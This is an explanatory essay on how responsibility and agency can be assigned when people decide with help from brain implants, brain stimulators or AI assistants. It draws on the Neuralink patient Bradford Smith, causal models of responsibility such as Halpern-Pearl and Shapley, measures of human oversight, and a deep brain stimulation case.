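# Agency and Responsibility When Human and AI Thinking Are Closely Coupled

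## What close coupling is and why it obscures who decided

Agency is the capacity to act for one's own reasons or goals, and the exercise of that capacity. People usually assume that a decision came from the agency of the person who made it, and they praise, blame or question that person accordingly. This assumption is less safe when a brain implant or an AI assistant is involved in the thinking, because the person and the system may influence each other so continuously that nobody, including the person, can easily tell which of them drove the result.

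Bradford Smith uses both kinds of device. Smith has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and can no longer speak. He was the third person to receive a brain implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, and uses it to move a computer cursor by thought. In spring 2025 he invited questions on the social media platform X and answered them with help from Grok, a chatbot from another Musk company, xAI. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he told MIT Technology Review, which reported the case that May.

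In one of the replies, Smith told another user that he was typing straight from his brain. Tangermann observed in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* that the reply contained several em-dashes, which chatbots use often. Grok had helped write it after Smith supplied some text and asked for full answers. On another occasion, a friend wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses. Smith picked one of the options the software offered, a bouquet of carrots, and the computer spoke it in a voice that a speech company had cloned from old recordings of him. He found the idea creative and funny. The advice was his in the sense that he chose it, but he would probably not have given it without the software.

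### How the devices work

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), implanted electrodes deliver electrical pulses to a chosen brain region. Doctors use it to treat Parkinson's disease, and researchers are testing it for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. A clinician sets the frequency, strength and duration of the pulses. In conventional, "open-loop" DBS, these settings stay fixed whatever the brain is doing at that moment (Lu and Miao, 2026, *Closed-loop neuromodulation*). The patient gives the device no commands, but its pulses can reach circuits involved in mood and motivation, and some Parkinson's patients have started to gamble or spend compulsively under stimulation.

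A closed-loop device reads brain activity and adjusts its own stimulation without a person's command. Electrodes record a signal, software estimates the brain's state from it, and a controller compares that estimate with a target and changes the pulses. In Parkinson's disease, a simple controller may increase stimulation whenever a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second grows too strong in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. Other controllers adjust stimulation continuously. Closed-loop devices have also been used for other conditions. *On The Verge of the Hybrid Mind* (Soekadar, Chandler and colleagues, 2021) describes a woman who had suffered up to eight seizures a day since the age of three, and whose seizures stopped after doctors replaced her first closed-loop stimulator with a newer one. Lu and Miao also list an experimental device for depression, so far with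 a result from a single patient, that responds to activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns recorded brain activity into commands for a computer, a voice or a limb. In July 2023 a surgeon at the University of California, Davis, placed four electrode arrays in the part of an ALS patient's brain that coordinates speech. Yehya, writing for the university, reported the team's explanation that the 256 electrodes pick up the attempt to move the speech muscles, and software translates the pattern into phonemes (the sound units of a language) and then into words. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the patient has used the system independently for two years and works full time. Such devices are still experimental, but trials are growing. Neuralink announced 21 participants in January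 2026 and is now recruiting for a pivotal trial, the kind regulators base approval on.

Many BCIs already contain a good deal of AI, because brain signals are noisy and carry little information per second. Soekadar and colleagues built a wheelchair with a camera-guided robotic arm. When the system detects from the user's brain signals that they intend to grasp a bottle, software locates the bottle and works out how to move the arm, so the machine supplies most of the movement toward the user's goal.

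An AI assistant such as Grok or ChatGPT has no connection to the brain. It runs on a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to answer requests usefully. The user types or speaks, and the model generates a reply piece by piece, based on the request and the conversation so far. Many assistants can also search documents, keep notes about the user between sessions and carry out tasks on a computer. Any influence they have on a user's thinking comes through what the user reads or hears, as it does with a colleague's advice.

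The devices differ in how they can affect what a person wants. DBS and closed-loop stimulation can change a patient's desires directly, and the patient cannot weigh an electrical pulse as they would an argument. Whether they do depends on the target, since a device that suppresses seizures may not affect the patient's desires. A BCI that only records brain activity carries out commands. Some BCIs also stimulate the brain, and one let a paralysed man feel which finger of his prosthetic hand had been touched, but this gave him a sensation rather than a desire. An AI assistant makes suggestions or carries out tasks it is given. It can change what a user wants only by persuasion, which the user has at least some chance to notice and resist.

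The line between carrying out and suggesting may not last long in BCIs. Willett (2025), a BCI researcher who presented to the German Ethics Council that September, expects future decoders to work with higher-level representations of language from brain areas outside the motor cortex. A decoder that starts from something like a meaning, rather than from attempted muscle movements, would have to choose some of the words, much as Grok did for Smith. Willett thinks protecting user agency is a solvable engineering problem. That is plausible for stopping a device from speaking when its user wants to stay silent, but it is less clear what engineers would have to build to ensure that the wording was the user's own.

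### Five features of close coupling

In close coupling, a person and a device continuously influence each other's states while a decision is forming. Soekadar and colleagues use the narrower term "hybrid mind" for a brain and an AI-enabled device that exchange information in both directions and adapt to each other. This excludes chatbots, which have no link to the brain. But chatbots can also obscure who decided, and five features, all of which come in degrees, help explain when either kind of device does so.

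A device's speed matters relative to the time a person needs to examine what it has done. Lu and Miao give delays between sensing and stimulation of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds for Parkinson's devices and 100 to 500 milliseconds for epilepsy devices. No one can reflect on an adjustment in that time. A calculator is also quick, but it does nothing until someone enters a problem, so the person sets the pace.

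In two-way adaptation, the person and the device each change in response to the other. Smith wrote (with Grok's help) that his cursor at first behaved like a drunk mouse, and that control came after weeks of practice with imagined hand and jaw movements. He also retunes the system himself, and ALS News Today's *1st ALS patient to get Neuralink brain implant finds new voice* quotes him on a tool for adjusting how the cursor drifts. The first British recipient, by contrast, was moving a cursor the day after surgery, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*. Still, decoders have needed regular retuning to their users, and in October 2026 Neuralink presented it as an advance that some of its decoders had worked for weeks without any. Once both sides have adapted, the skill belongs to the pair, and it becomes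 difficult to attribute a particular success or error to either one.

Opacity, the difficulty of finding out what the device did and why, depends on who is asking. An engineer can read a simple threshold rule in a stimulator, while the patient feels nothing when the rule takes effect. If the device uses a learned decoder, the engineer may not be able to explain its behavior either, and Lu and Miao treat such "black box" models as a concern for clinical use. Whether patients experience the stimulation as part of their own agency or as an outside influence is largely unexplored, according to Haag, Starke and colleagues (2025) in *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*. They reviewed 66 clinical studies of closed-loop systems and found none that evaluated effects on patients' identity.

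A device can also influence a person before they consider any options. It may determine which possibilities come to mind or how attractive they feel, so even a careful comparison starts from options the device has shaped. The bouquet of carrots is a harmless example. A stimulator that lifts mood could have a similar effect without any verbal suggestion.

Difficulty of removal covers both taking the device away and doing without it afterwards. Eight of the studies that Haag and colleagues reviewed reported removing a system, but removing an implant requires surgery, and the symptoms may come back. Soekadar and colleagues note that some research participants were sad when a study ended and they lost the use of their BCI. The harder a device is to remove, the less anyone can learn from asking what the person would have decided without it, because they would be in a very different condition.

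No standard scale exists for any of this, so the following ratings are rough comparisons.

| | Speed | Two-way adaptation | Opacity | Influence before the person considers options | Difficulty of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Chatbot | Medium | Medium | High | Medium: high for an open question, low for checking a finished draft | Low, rising with habit |
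| Smith's set-up | High for the cursor, medium for drafts | High | High | High when the software offers the options | High for the implant, low for Grok |
| Closed-loop stimulator | High | High | High for the patient | High if it acts on mood or drive, low if it only stops seizures | High |

Smith's set-up scores high in every column. The implant accounts for the speed, most of the adaptation and the difficulty of removal, while the chatbot accounts for the influence on what he ends up saying. Because typing is slow for him, he has a strong reason to let the chatbot do the drafting. Eran Klein, a neurologist at the University of Washington, described the result to MIT Technology Review as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. The chatbot, which anyone can use, is therefore a greater threat to Smith's authorship than the implant, which required brain surgery.

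Soekadar and colleagues argue that in a tightly integrated system it may be impossible to tell the device's inputs from the brain's, because each can be a precondition of the other. Their argument is most convincing for adaptive stimulators. In Smith's case, saved copies of his text and Grok's draft would show where each word came from, but not what he would have written if typing had been easy or how closely he read the draft before posting it. Those facts matter at least as much to whether the reply was his.

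### Four questions about who decided

People who ask who decided may have any of four questions in mind:

- What caused the decision? This concerns the contributions of the person, the device and everything else that made a difference to the outcome.
- Whose agency did it express? This asks whose reasons or goals the decision served. The sense of agency, which is the feeling of being the one who brings about an action or outcome, is some evidence here, but it can be mistaken.
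- Who is to blame for it, or deserves the praise? This is the question of moral responsibility, which most theories tie to control and knowledge.
- Who must answer for it? Accountability means that a role, rule or institution requires someone to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Liability, a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment, is a separate matter and need not follow moral blame.

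Smith answers the last question in his remark to MIT Technology Review. He accepts that he must answer for what appears under his name, and he may also be accepting any blame. The remark leaves open how much of a reply came from Grok and whether the reply expressed what he thought.

These questions can have different answers in ordinary life as well. A government minister may have to answer for a department's mistake without having caused it or deserving blame for it. When the UC Davis patient speaks through the implant, a computer produces every sound, yet no one would doubt that the sentence expresses the patient's agency. If a stimulator made a patient reckless in a way no doctor had foreseen, the stimulator would be the obvious cause of the patient's act and perhaps no one would be to blame, but a court might still order the manufacturer to pay.

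Discussions of coupled systems often move from asking who produced an action to asking who is legally responsible for it. Soekadar and colleagues imagine a paralysed person whose BCI relies heavily on AI, and ask how anyone could tell which parts of an action come from the person's volition and which from the software. They add that the problem becomes especially controversial in court. It may be less of an obstacle there than they suggest, because product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for the harm a defective device causes without anyone first dividing the user's action into human and machine shares. The division matters much more for blame, since it bears on how much control the user had.

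### A physician and an assistant

The same four questions arise in jobs where no one has an implant. In an invented example, a hospital physician is about to see a patient with shortness of breath. The patient's record contains several hundred entries, and an AI assistant has already filtered it down to the dozen it scores as most relevant. The screen shows these entries beside a ranked list of possible diagnoses. While the physician talks to and examines the patient, the assistant drafts the clinical note, including an assessment and a plan.

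The physician can open the full record, reorder the list and rewrite the note. Over the past year the software has adjusted its selections to the entries she opens and the edits she makes, and she has become used to starting from its list. She is an AI-augmented decision maker, meaning that she has the authority to decide and forms her judgment with continuous help from an AI system. The hospital allows only her to make the final diagnosis and order treatment, and she signs the note.

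## Causal contribution: which component made the difference

Suppose the physician's patient has a blood clot in the lung. The assistant ranks heart failure first, the physician signs a note ordering treatment for heart failure, and nobody finds the clot until the next day. To learn whether the mistake came from her or from the software, investigators would normally imagine removing one factor and ask whether the outcome would change. Would she have ordered the right scan if the assistant had ranked the clot first? Would she have overruled the ranking if she had noticed the patient's swollen leg?

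### The but-for test

Both questions apply the but-for test, under which a factor caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test checks for counterfactual dependence, meaning that the outcome would have been different had the factor been different. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, traces the idea to the philosopher David Hume and calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. Most events have several but-for causes. If the answer to both questions is yes, the ranking and the overlooked leg both caused the mistake.

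The but-for test fails when the person's action and the AI's would each have been enough to cause the outcome. Suppose another hospital scans a patient if either the physician or the software requests it. Both request a scan, the patient turns out not to need one, and the dye causes an allergic reaction. Either request alone would have led to the same scan, so by the but-for test neither caused it, although nothing else did. Halpern gives the example of a forest fire in which an arsonist drops a match just as lightning strikes, and either alone would have burned the forest down.

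Timing adds another difficulty, which philosophers call preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Nearly everyone would say that Suzy broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock, right behind hers, would have broken it anyway. Similarly, in the hospital, the software might send the patient for a scan at 10:00 when the physician was going to do so at 10:05.

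When a person and an AI assistant could each have caused an error alone, neither counts as a cause under the but-for test. Such cases will be common wherever people make decisions with good software. A competent physician and a competent AI assistant agree most of the time, and if they learned from similar records, they may make some of the same errors.

### The Halpern-Pearl account

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of when one particular event causes another, called actual causation, that handles these cases. It begins with a model of variables and equations. Let *P* be 1 if the physician requests the scan and 0 if not, let *A* be the same for the software, and let *S* be 1 if the scan takes place and 0 if not. If either request is enough, *S* = max(*A*, *P*). If the hospital requires both, *S* = min(*A*, *P*).

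The equations describe what would happen if someone set one variable without changing the rest of the model. If *A* is set to 0 when *P* is 1, there is still a scan under the first equation but not under the second. Experiments that vary the AI's advice make a similar intervention with real people.

In this account, a factor is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The factor and the outcome both really occurred.
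- Under some permitted setting of the other variables, changing the factor would change the outcome.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a match can be a cause of a fire, but dropping a match and sneezing cannot.

The second condition matters most in the scan case, where it allows the inquiry to suppose that the software had made no request. The scan then depends on the physician's request, so her request was a cause. By the same reasoning, the software's request was also a cause.

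The word "permitted" keeps Billy's throw from counting as a cause in the same way. A good model of the bottle has extra variables for whether each rock hits it. Billy's rock did not hit, and if that fact stays fixed, his throw makes no difference. A model of the hospital could also include a variable for which request the scanner acted on. The software's request at 10:00 would then be a cause of the scan, and the physician's plan for 10:05 would not.

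Researchers disagree about which settings to permit. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) proposes a stricter rule, under which the test may hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them. Testing the other request can then no longer involve supposing that the software made none. Where either request was enough, neither alone is a cause of the scan, but the two together are, and each is part of that cause. If the hospital required both requests, each is a cause by itself under both the old and new rules. The stricter rule therefore distinguishes these two cases, which the older versions do not.

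Halpern also considers two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river and kill the fish. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If 50 kilograms is enough, each is a cause under the older versions of the definition, but under the stricter version only the two together are a cause. If it takes 80 kilograms, only the larger polluter is a cause under the stricter version. The older versions may also count the smaller one, depending on whether the larger could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms. Courts would usually want to hold the smaller company partly to blame. Halpern is not sure what the right answer is, and says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any one definition is right.

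The choice of causal model can matter as much as the definition of causation. If an inquiry's model begins when the physician opens her screen, it has no variable for the software's filtering of the record, so the filtering cannot count as a cause. Halpern sees this dependence on the model as an advantage, because it moves the dispute to whether the model fits the facts. That is reasonable, but a hospital and a software vendor will disagree about which variables to include. An inquiry that finds "the physician caused the error" should list the variables in its model.

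It is also somewhat unclear what it means to suppose that the physician had decided otherwise. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses two kinds of counterfactual. An interventional counterfactual changes her decision and leaves everything before it as it was. A backtracking counterfactual keeps the causal equations intact and traces a different decision back to earlier circumstances that would have led to it, such as a quieter ward or an extra hour of sleep. The backtracking version is closer to what hospital investigators usually want to know, since they hope to prevent the next mistake.

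Halpern simplifies the account by restricting it to models without feedback, in which a variable never affects something that affects it in turn. This fits close coupling badly, because the physician's edits influence what the software selects, and its selections influence her later edits. Treating the edits and selections at each date as separate variables removes the circle, since her edits in March affect the selections in April, which affect her edits in April. This is useful only if someone kept a record of each step. With a closed-loop stimulator that adjusts itself within a fraction of a second, the chain would be extremely long, and nobody knows the equations for the patient's side of it.

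### Degrees of responsibility

Actual causation is all or nothing, which seems crude. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, each voter is a cause of the victory on the older Halpern-Pearl definition, just as each of the winner's six voters is after a 6–5 result. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore define a degree of responsibility, meaning causal rather than moral responsibility. The degree is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the factor. If the factor is not a cause, its degree is 0. After a 6–5 vote, no other change is needed, so each of the six has degree 1. After an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before one voter became decisive, so each has degree 1/6.

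The scan gives two simple cases:

- **The hospital requires both approvals, and both come.** Withdrawing either one stops the scan. No other change is necessary, so *k* is 0 and each approval has degree 1.
- **Either approval is enough, and both come.** The physician's approval becomes decisive only if the software's disappears. That is one change, so *k* is 1 and each approval has degree 1/2.

The degrees need not add up to 1, so a degree of 1/2 does not mean half of the responsibility. They add up to 2 when the hospital requires both approvals, to 6 after the 6–5 vote and to 11/6 after the 11–0 vote. A physician with degree 1 may have been one of several people who were each indispensable. Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

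A hospital could also exploit the measure to lower a physician's degree of responsibility by adding approvers. Suppose it adds a third approver and any one approval is enough. If all three approve, the physician's degree falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although she has done the same thing as before. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to check fault tolerance in machinery, since a system is safer when no single component is critical. For people, the lower degree looks more like an excuse, and Chockler and Halpern note that tort law often rejects it. A wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because someone else also caused the injury, and the victim can sometimes recover full damages from whichever wrongdoer can pay.

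Preemption is a problem here too, because the throw itself doesn't determine Suzy's degree of responsibility. In the model that records which rock hit the bottle, her degree is 1 if the analysis allows for a situation in which Billy throws and misses, and 1/2 if it excludes that situation because Billy never misses.

Even so, the measure seems to capture part of how people assign responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research in the social sciences, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which players counted triangles and participants judged each player's responsibility for the group's result. A modified version of the Chockler-Halpern model predicted the judgments better than either a plain counterfactual model or a model based on how far each player's count was from the right number. So people appear to care about how close someone was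 to being decisive, though they may care about other things too.

### Dividing a joint result

Managers and lawyers often want each component's contribution stated as a percentage, with the percentages adding up to 100. In an invented example of a yes/no diagnosis, guessing is right 50% of the time, the physician alone 60%, the software alone 70%, and the two together 85%. Together they gain 35 percentage points over guessing, and calculating each one's contribution requires deciding how many of those points came from the software.

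How much credit the software gets depends on whether one adds it before or after the physician. Adding it after the physician raises accuracy from 60% to 85%, a gain of 25 points. Adding it first raises accuracy from 50% to 70%, a gain of 20 points.

| Order | Software's points | Physician's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software first, then physician | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Physician first, then software | 25 | 10 | 35 |
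| Average of the two orders | 22.5 | 12.5 | 35 |

Crediting each party with what it adds to the other's work gives 25 + 15 = 40 points, more than the 35 they achieve together. Crediting each with what it achieves alone gives only 20 + 10 = 30. The missing 5 points come from the interaction. Perhaps the physician notices the swollen leg, the software finds an old entry about a clot, and neither clue is convincing without the other. In that case, there is no further fact about which of them earned those 5 points.

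The last row of the table is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each party's contribution over every order in which the parties could join. With two parties, it splits the interaction equally between them. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, restate a well-known argument for the Shapley value, which is that no other method meets three requirements. The scores must add up to the total, parties that contribute equally must get equal scores, and a party's score must depend only on its own marginal contributions and never fall when they rise.

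These requirements are attractive, but someone could reasonably reject one and instead divide the interaction in proportion to what each party achieves alone. That gives the software about 23.3 points and the physician about 11.7, which also add up to 35. One objection is that the physician's score would change if the software improved on its own, even if everything she added stayed the same. A hospital that wanted to reward stronger members of a team might not mind.

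The Shapley value has flaws too. Triantafyllou and colleagues study blame for a group's shortfall from the best result it could have achieved, and show that the Shapley value can assign a party more of the shortfall than that party could have prevented by itself. With the figures above, the shortfall would be 35 points if the physician and the software had both been guessing. The physician alone could have recovered only 10 of those points, but her Shapley score is 12.5.

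They also show, more worryingly for practical use, that an agent can receive more blame after switching to a better way of acting, even when no one else changes their behavior. A hospital that tied penalties to such scores could end up punishing improvement. Their own method avoids this but leaves some of the shortfall unassigned. Which method to use depends on what the scores are for, so the Shapley value is a convention for dividing credit and does not establish where the credit belongs.

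Close coupling makes even the starting figures uncertain. After a year of beginning from the software's list, the physician may be less accurate alone than she was before, or more accurate because she has learned from it. "The physician alone" could mean her today without the software, or her as she would be if the hospital had never bought it. These two baselines would give different divisions of causal contribution.

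### How much a person departs from the machine

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, measure something else: how much of the variation in a system's decisions the machine leaves unexplained. They reject the Chockler-Halpern measure for this purpose because it applies to one known set of actions, whereas a designer needs an average over many uncertain future cases. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, a measure of how uncertain a variable is. For a variable *X* with possible values *x*,

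*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. The conditional entropy *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains about *X* once *Y* is known. If *Z* is the action the whole system takes, human responsibility is

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | everything the automation measured, concluded and chose) / *H*(*Z*).

When the automation only recommends *Y* and the person's choice *X* settles the action, the score becomes *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*). It is 0 if the recommendation completely determines the person's choice and 1 if the choice is independent of the recommendation.

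Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a simplified weapon system that labels objects as targets or non-targets, with a human operator who makes the final choice. They assume the operator is rational and knows how reliable the system is. When the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the operator's score drops below 20%, and above three times it is close to zero. The operator can always overrule the system, but has little reason to do so with worse information. The score rises again if the operator and the system weigh mistakes very differently, for instance if the operator puts far more weight on not hitting a civilian. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

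However, the score has a serious flaw as a measure of what a person contributed, because random departures from a recommendation raise it. Suppose a physician receives a yes/no recommendation that is "yes" half the time, and departs from it at random in 10% of cases. Her own answers are also "yes" half the time, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining uncertainty is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits. Her responsibility score is therefore 0.47, even though she has contributed only noise.

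Adding one assumption, that the recommendation is right 90% of the time for both answers, allows a comparison of several kinds of user.

| What the person does | Departs from the AI | Accuracy | Responsibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation | 0% | 90% | 0 |
| Departs at random one time in ten | 10% | 82% | 0.47 |
| Departs exactly when the AI is wrong | 10% | 100% | 0.47 |
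| Reverses every recommendation | 100% | 10% | 0 |
| Ignores the AI and flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The measure gives the same score to a physician who catches every error and one whose finger slips one time in ten. Someone who decides by flipping a coin gets the maximum score. Someone who carefully checks a flawless system and always agrees with it would score 0, the same as a person who never looks.

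This is because Douer and Meyer explicitly assume that their model contains no internal noise, so any uncertainty the automation leaves over must come from the human. In the weapon example, they also assume a perfectly rational operator, who would depart from the system only because of other information or different priorities. Under that assumption, leftover uncertainty is a fair sign of a real contribution, but it isn't when people are tired or careless, and an auditor would then need to check whether their departures improved the decisions.

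A second limitation is that the formula requires stable probabilities, which can be estimated from many cases. Douer and Meyer suggest waiting until people have finished learning the system before computing a score, but in close coupling the person and the software may never finish adapting to each other.

The entropy measure also does not work for a single past decision, because one event has no distribution. Douer and Meyer (2023) offer two substitutes in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. The paper opens with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorized trading in 2011. Its chief executive resigned after an inquiry found that staff had failed to act on a warning from the bank's risk system. Whether that was fair depends partly on what the staff knew and how reliable such warnings usually were.

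One substitute compares the probabilities the person should reach from all the information, from the system's information alone, and from their own information alone. The closer the full estimate is to the one from the system's information alone, the lower the human score. Suppose the physician's own examination suggests a 20% chance of a clot, the software's information suggests 70%, and properly combining the two gives 60%. Her score is then about 0.2. If both sources had suggested the same figure, it would be 0.5.

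The other substitute rates how reasonable her action was, given what she knew, by comparing its expected benefit with that of the best available option. The rating is 1 if she chose the best option. This improves on entropy because a random slip that harms the patient gets a low rating. But the estimate from "her own information alone" is hard to obtain when the software chose which dozen entries she read.

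### Gates and switches

The measures so far concern how much difference a component made. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, look instead at the person's position in the process. Some people are gates, meaning the process cannot produce an effective decision without them. Others are switches, who can stop, change or override decisions that the process produces by default. Baum and Laux use this distinction to clarify two common terms, defining a "human in the loop" as a gate and a "human on the loop" as a switch.

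An older scale of automation shows how easily people miss the distinction. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. If the human falls asleep, the computer acts at level 6 but not at level 5, yet the scale presents the change as one more step toward autonomy.

The physician is a gate for the clinical note because it has no force until she signs it. She remains a gate even if she signs every note within two seconds without reading it, because the process would still stop without her signature. Smith is also a gate when he picks one of the replies a chatbot has drafted, because the computer does not speak until he chooses.

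Oversight, as Baum and Laux use the word, requires someone who is prepared and able to monitor the process and step in to reduce risk. This makes it a demanding form of the switch role, and a routine sign-off does not qualify. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study that adopts their distinction, states that a gate someone passes routinely "supplies no oversight at all".

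The unthinking signer also shows how far causal measures can diverge. If she had withheld her signature, the treatment would not have gone ahead, so her approval has a Chockler-Halpern degree of 1. If she accepts every recommendation, her Douer-Meyer score is 0. Both figures are correct, because the treatment needed her signature but the choice of treatment did not depend on her own judgment. An institution defending its safeguards will be tempted to quote the Chockler-Halpern degree, while a physician facing a complaint will prefer the Douer-Meyer score.

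One person can be a gate for one process and a switch for another. The physician is a gate for the note but a switch for the filtering, because the software filters the record whether or not she acts, and she can open the full record if she distrusts the result. When someone acting as a switch steps in, she becomes necessary for that particular result. If she watches and lets a good result through, she makes no causal difference to it, since the result would have been the same had she been asleep. Her attention still matters, because she would have stopped a bad result.

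A switch is useful only if someone has time to use it. Baum and Laux distinguish people who can intervene before a decision takes effect from those who review past decisions or set limits in advance. Only the first group can alter a given decision. A patient with a closed-loop stimulator has no time to stop an adjustment. The clinician who sets the upper limit for the pulses has some control over the range of possible adjustments, but not over any single one.

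Baum and Laux distinguish a person's causal position from whether the person could have formed the same judgment without the system. For example, two physicians may both be gates, even though one reads the full record first and the other knows about the patient only from the software's summary.

### Knowledge, reasons and authority

Chockler and Halpern account for what a person knew with a second quantity, the degree of blame. This is the degree of responsibility the person should have expected to bear, averaged over the situations they thought possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and none of them knows which rifle has the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any of the rifles, all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

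The same calculation applies to the missed clot. Suppose the physician thought there was a 5% chance that the software had left out an entry that would change the diagnosis. Her signature would have degree of responsibility 1 for the mistake if it had and 0 if it hadn't, so her degree of blame is 0.05. If the hospital had circulated an audit that put the chance at 30%, and she should have read it, her degree of blame relative to what she should have known is 0.3. The causal facts are the same in both calculations, so a court would have to decide which state of knowledge counts.

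The degree of blame still doesn't account for why she signed. Chockler and Halpern deliberately exclude intentions and alternative actions, though they accept that moral judgment needs both. One physician might sign because she weighed the evidence and found heart failure more likely, and another because her shift was ending. Their signatures could have the same effect and the same degree of responsibility. If the physicians also had the same beliefs about the risk, they could have the same degree of blame, even though only the first physician's decision expressed a medical judgment.

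Causal contribution also leaves out authority. Douer and Meyer separate causal responsibility from role responsibility, the duties an institution assigns to someone, and warn that the two may not match. An operator may have the duty to prevent accidents without the power to stop the machine, or may have the power but too little information to use it well. Baum and Laux similarly say that a person in the right causal position also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it effectively. If a clerk must press a key to release each treatment order, treatment depends on the clerk as well as the physician. But the hospital has given the physician, not the clerk, the right to refuse an order because the diagnosis looks wrong.

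## What switching a brain stimulator on and off shows

A clinician can switch off a deep brain stimulator, see what changes in the patient, and switch it on again. The patient has the same genes, upbringing and marriage in both conditions, so none of these can explain a difference. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, say such comparisons within one patient are part of the appeal of deep brain stimulation for researchers. Surgery that destroys brain tissue does not allow them. The comparison is also closer to a real test than anything possible in the physician's case, because nobody can repeat her afternoon without the software's ranking. Any answer about what she would have done relies on imagination or on averages from other cases.

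### Mr. B. and Johnny Cash

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr. B., a patient in Amsterdam who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) for 46 years. People with OCD have intrusive thoughts they cannot dismiss, and feel driven to repeat acts that relieve the anxiety. Mr. B. feared uncertainty, constantly sought reassurance and hoarded. At 59 he scored 33 out of 40 on the standard symptom scale, which counts as extremely severe, and neither drugs nor therapy had helped enough.

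In December 2006 surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Within six weeks his anxiety and obsessions had eased, and the team then added cognitive behavioral therapy. Within six months his score had fallen to 8, which is in the mild range. He felt confident, calm and assertive, and started calling himself "Mr. B. II".

Music had never mattered much to him. For decades he had listened to Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and the Rolling Stones, whom he preferred. About half a year after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and played almost nothing else for years without tiring of them. But whenever the stimulators ran down or switched off by accident, he returned to his old favorites and ignored Cash, apparently without noticing the change.

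Mr. B.'s old taste returned when the battery ran out, even though he was still 60 or older, he had still had the therapy, and the electrodes had still passed through the same tissue. None of these is therefore enough to explain the new taste. Mantione and colleagues conclude that the immediate return of the old taste suggests a direct causal link with the stimulation.

It is much less clear that the link was direct. The case report offers several explanations. The nucleus accumbens may encode musical preferences on its own. Or stimulation may have altered the circuits that connect it to the frontal cortex, and so changed how Mr. B. responded to rhythm and tone, which would fit his particular liking for the songs' fast tempo and Cash's low voice. The report also considers whether Cash was a new obsession, but rejects this because the listening was pleasant and did not relieve any anxiety,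 and Mr. B. was not distressed when he had to do without it.

Their last explanation is self-confidence. Mr. B. felt like the hero of a film while listening, and he remarked that Cash seemed to go together with DBS. If so, the pulses relieved his illness, the relief made him confident, and he came to like a singer who suited that confidence.

Every explanation except a new obsession, which doesn't fit his behavior, predicts that he would lose interest in Cash when the battery ran out. If the stimulation brought relief and the relief brought confidence, both would end when the stimulation did. De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed the same man, whom they call Adrian, for *Becoming more oneself?* (2017). They report that his compulsions returned immediately when his doctors tried other settings, which makes the self-confidence explanation harder to dismiss.

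Pugh and colleagues explain when an on/off comparison can separate a direct effect of stimulation from the effect of getting better. If a patient's personality changes under stimulation without any relief from the illness, and the change disappears when the device is off, that supports a direct effect. If the patient gets relief but no change in personality, then relief does not by itself produce such changes. But if relief and personality change both appear when the device is on and disappear when it is off, the result fits both explanations. This is the case for Mr. B. and, they think, for many of the patients whose personalities change.

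To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a comparison group that had improved just as much, from the same starting point, without stimulation. Few such people exist, because doctors usually offer DBS only after other treatments have failed.

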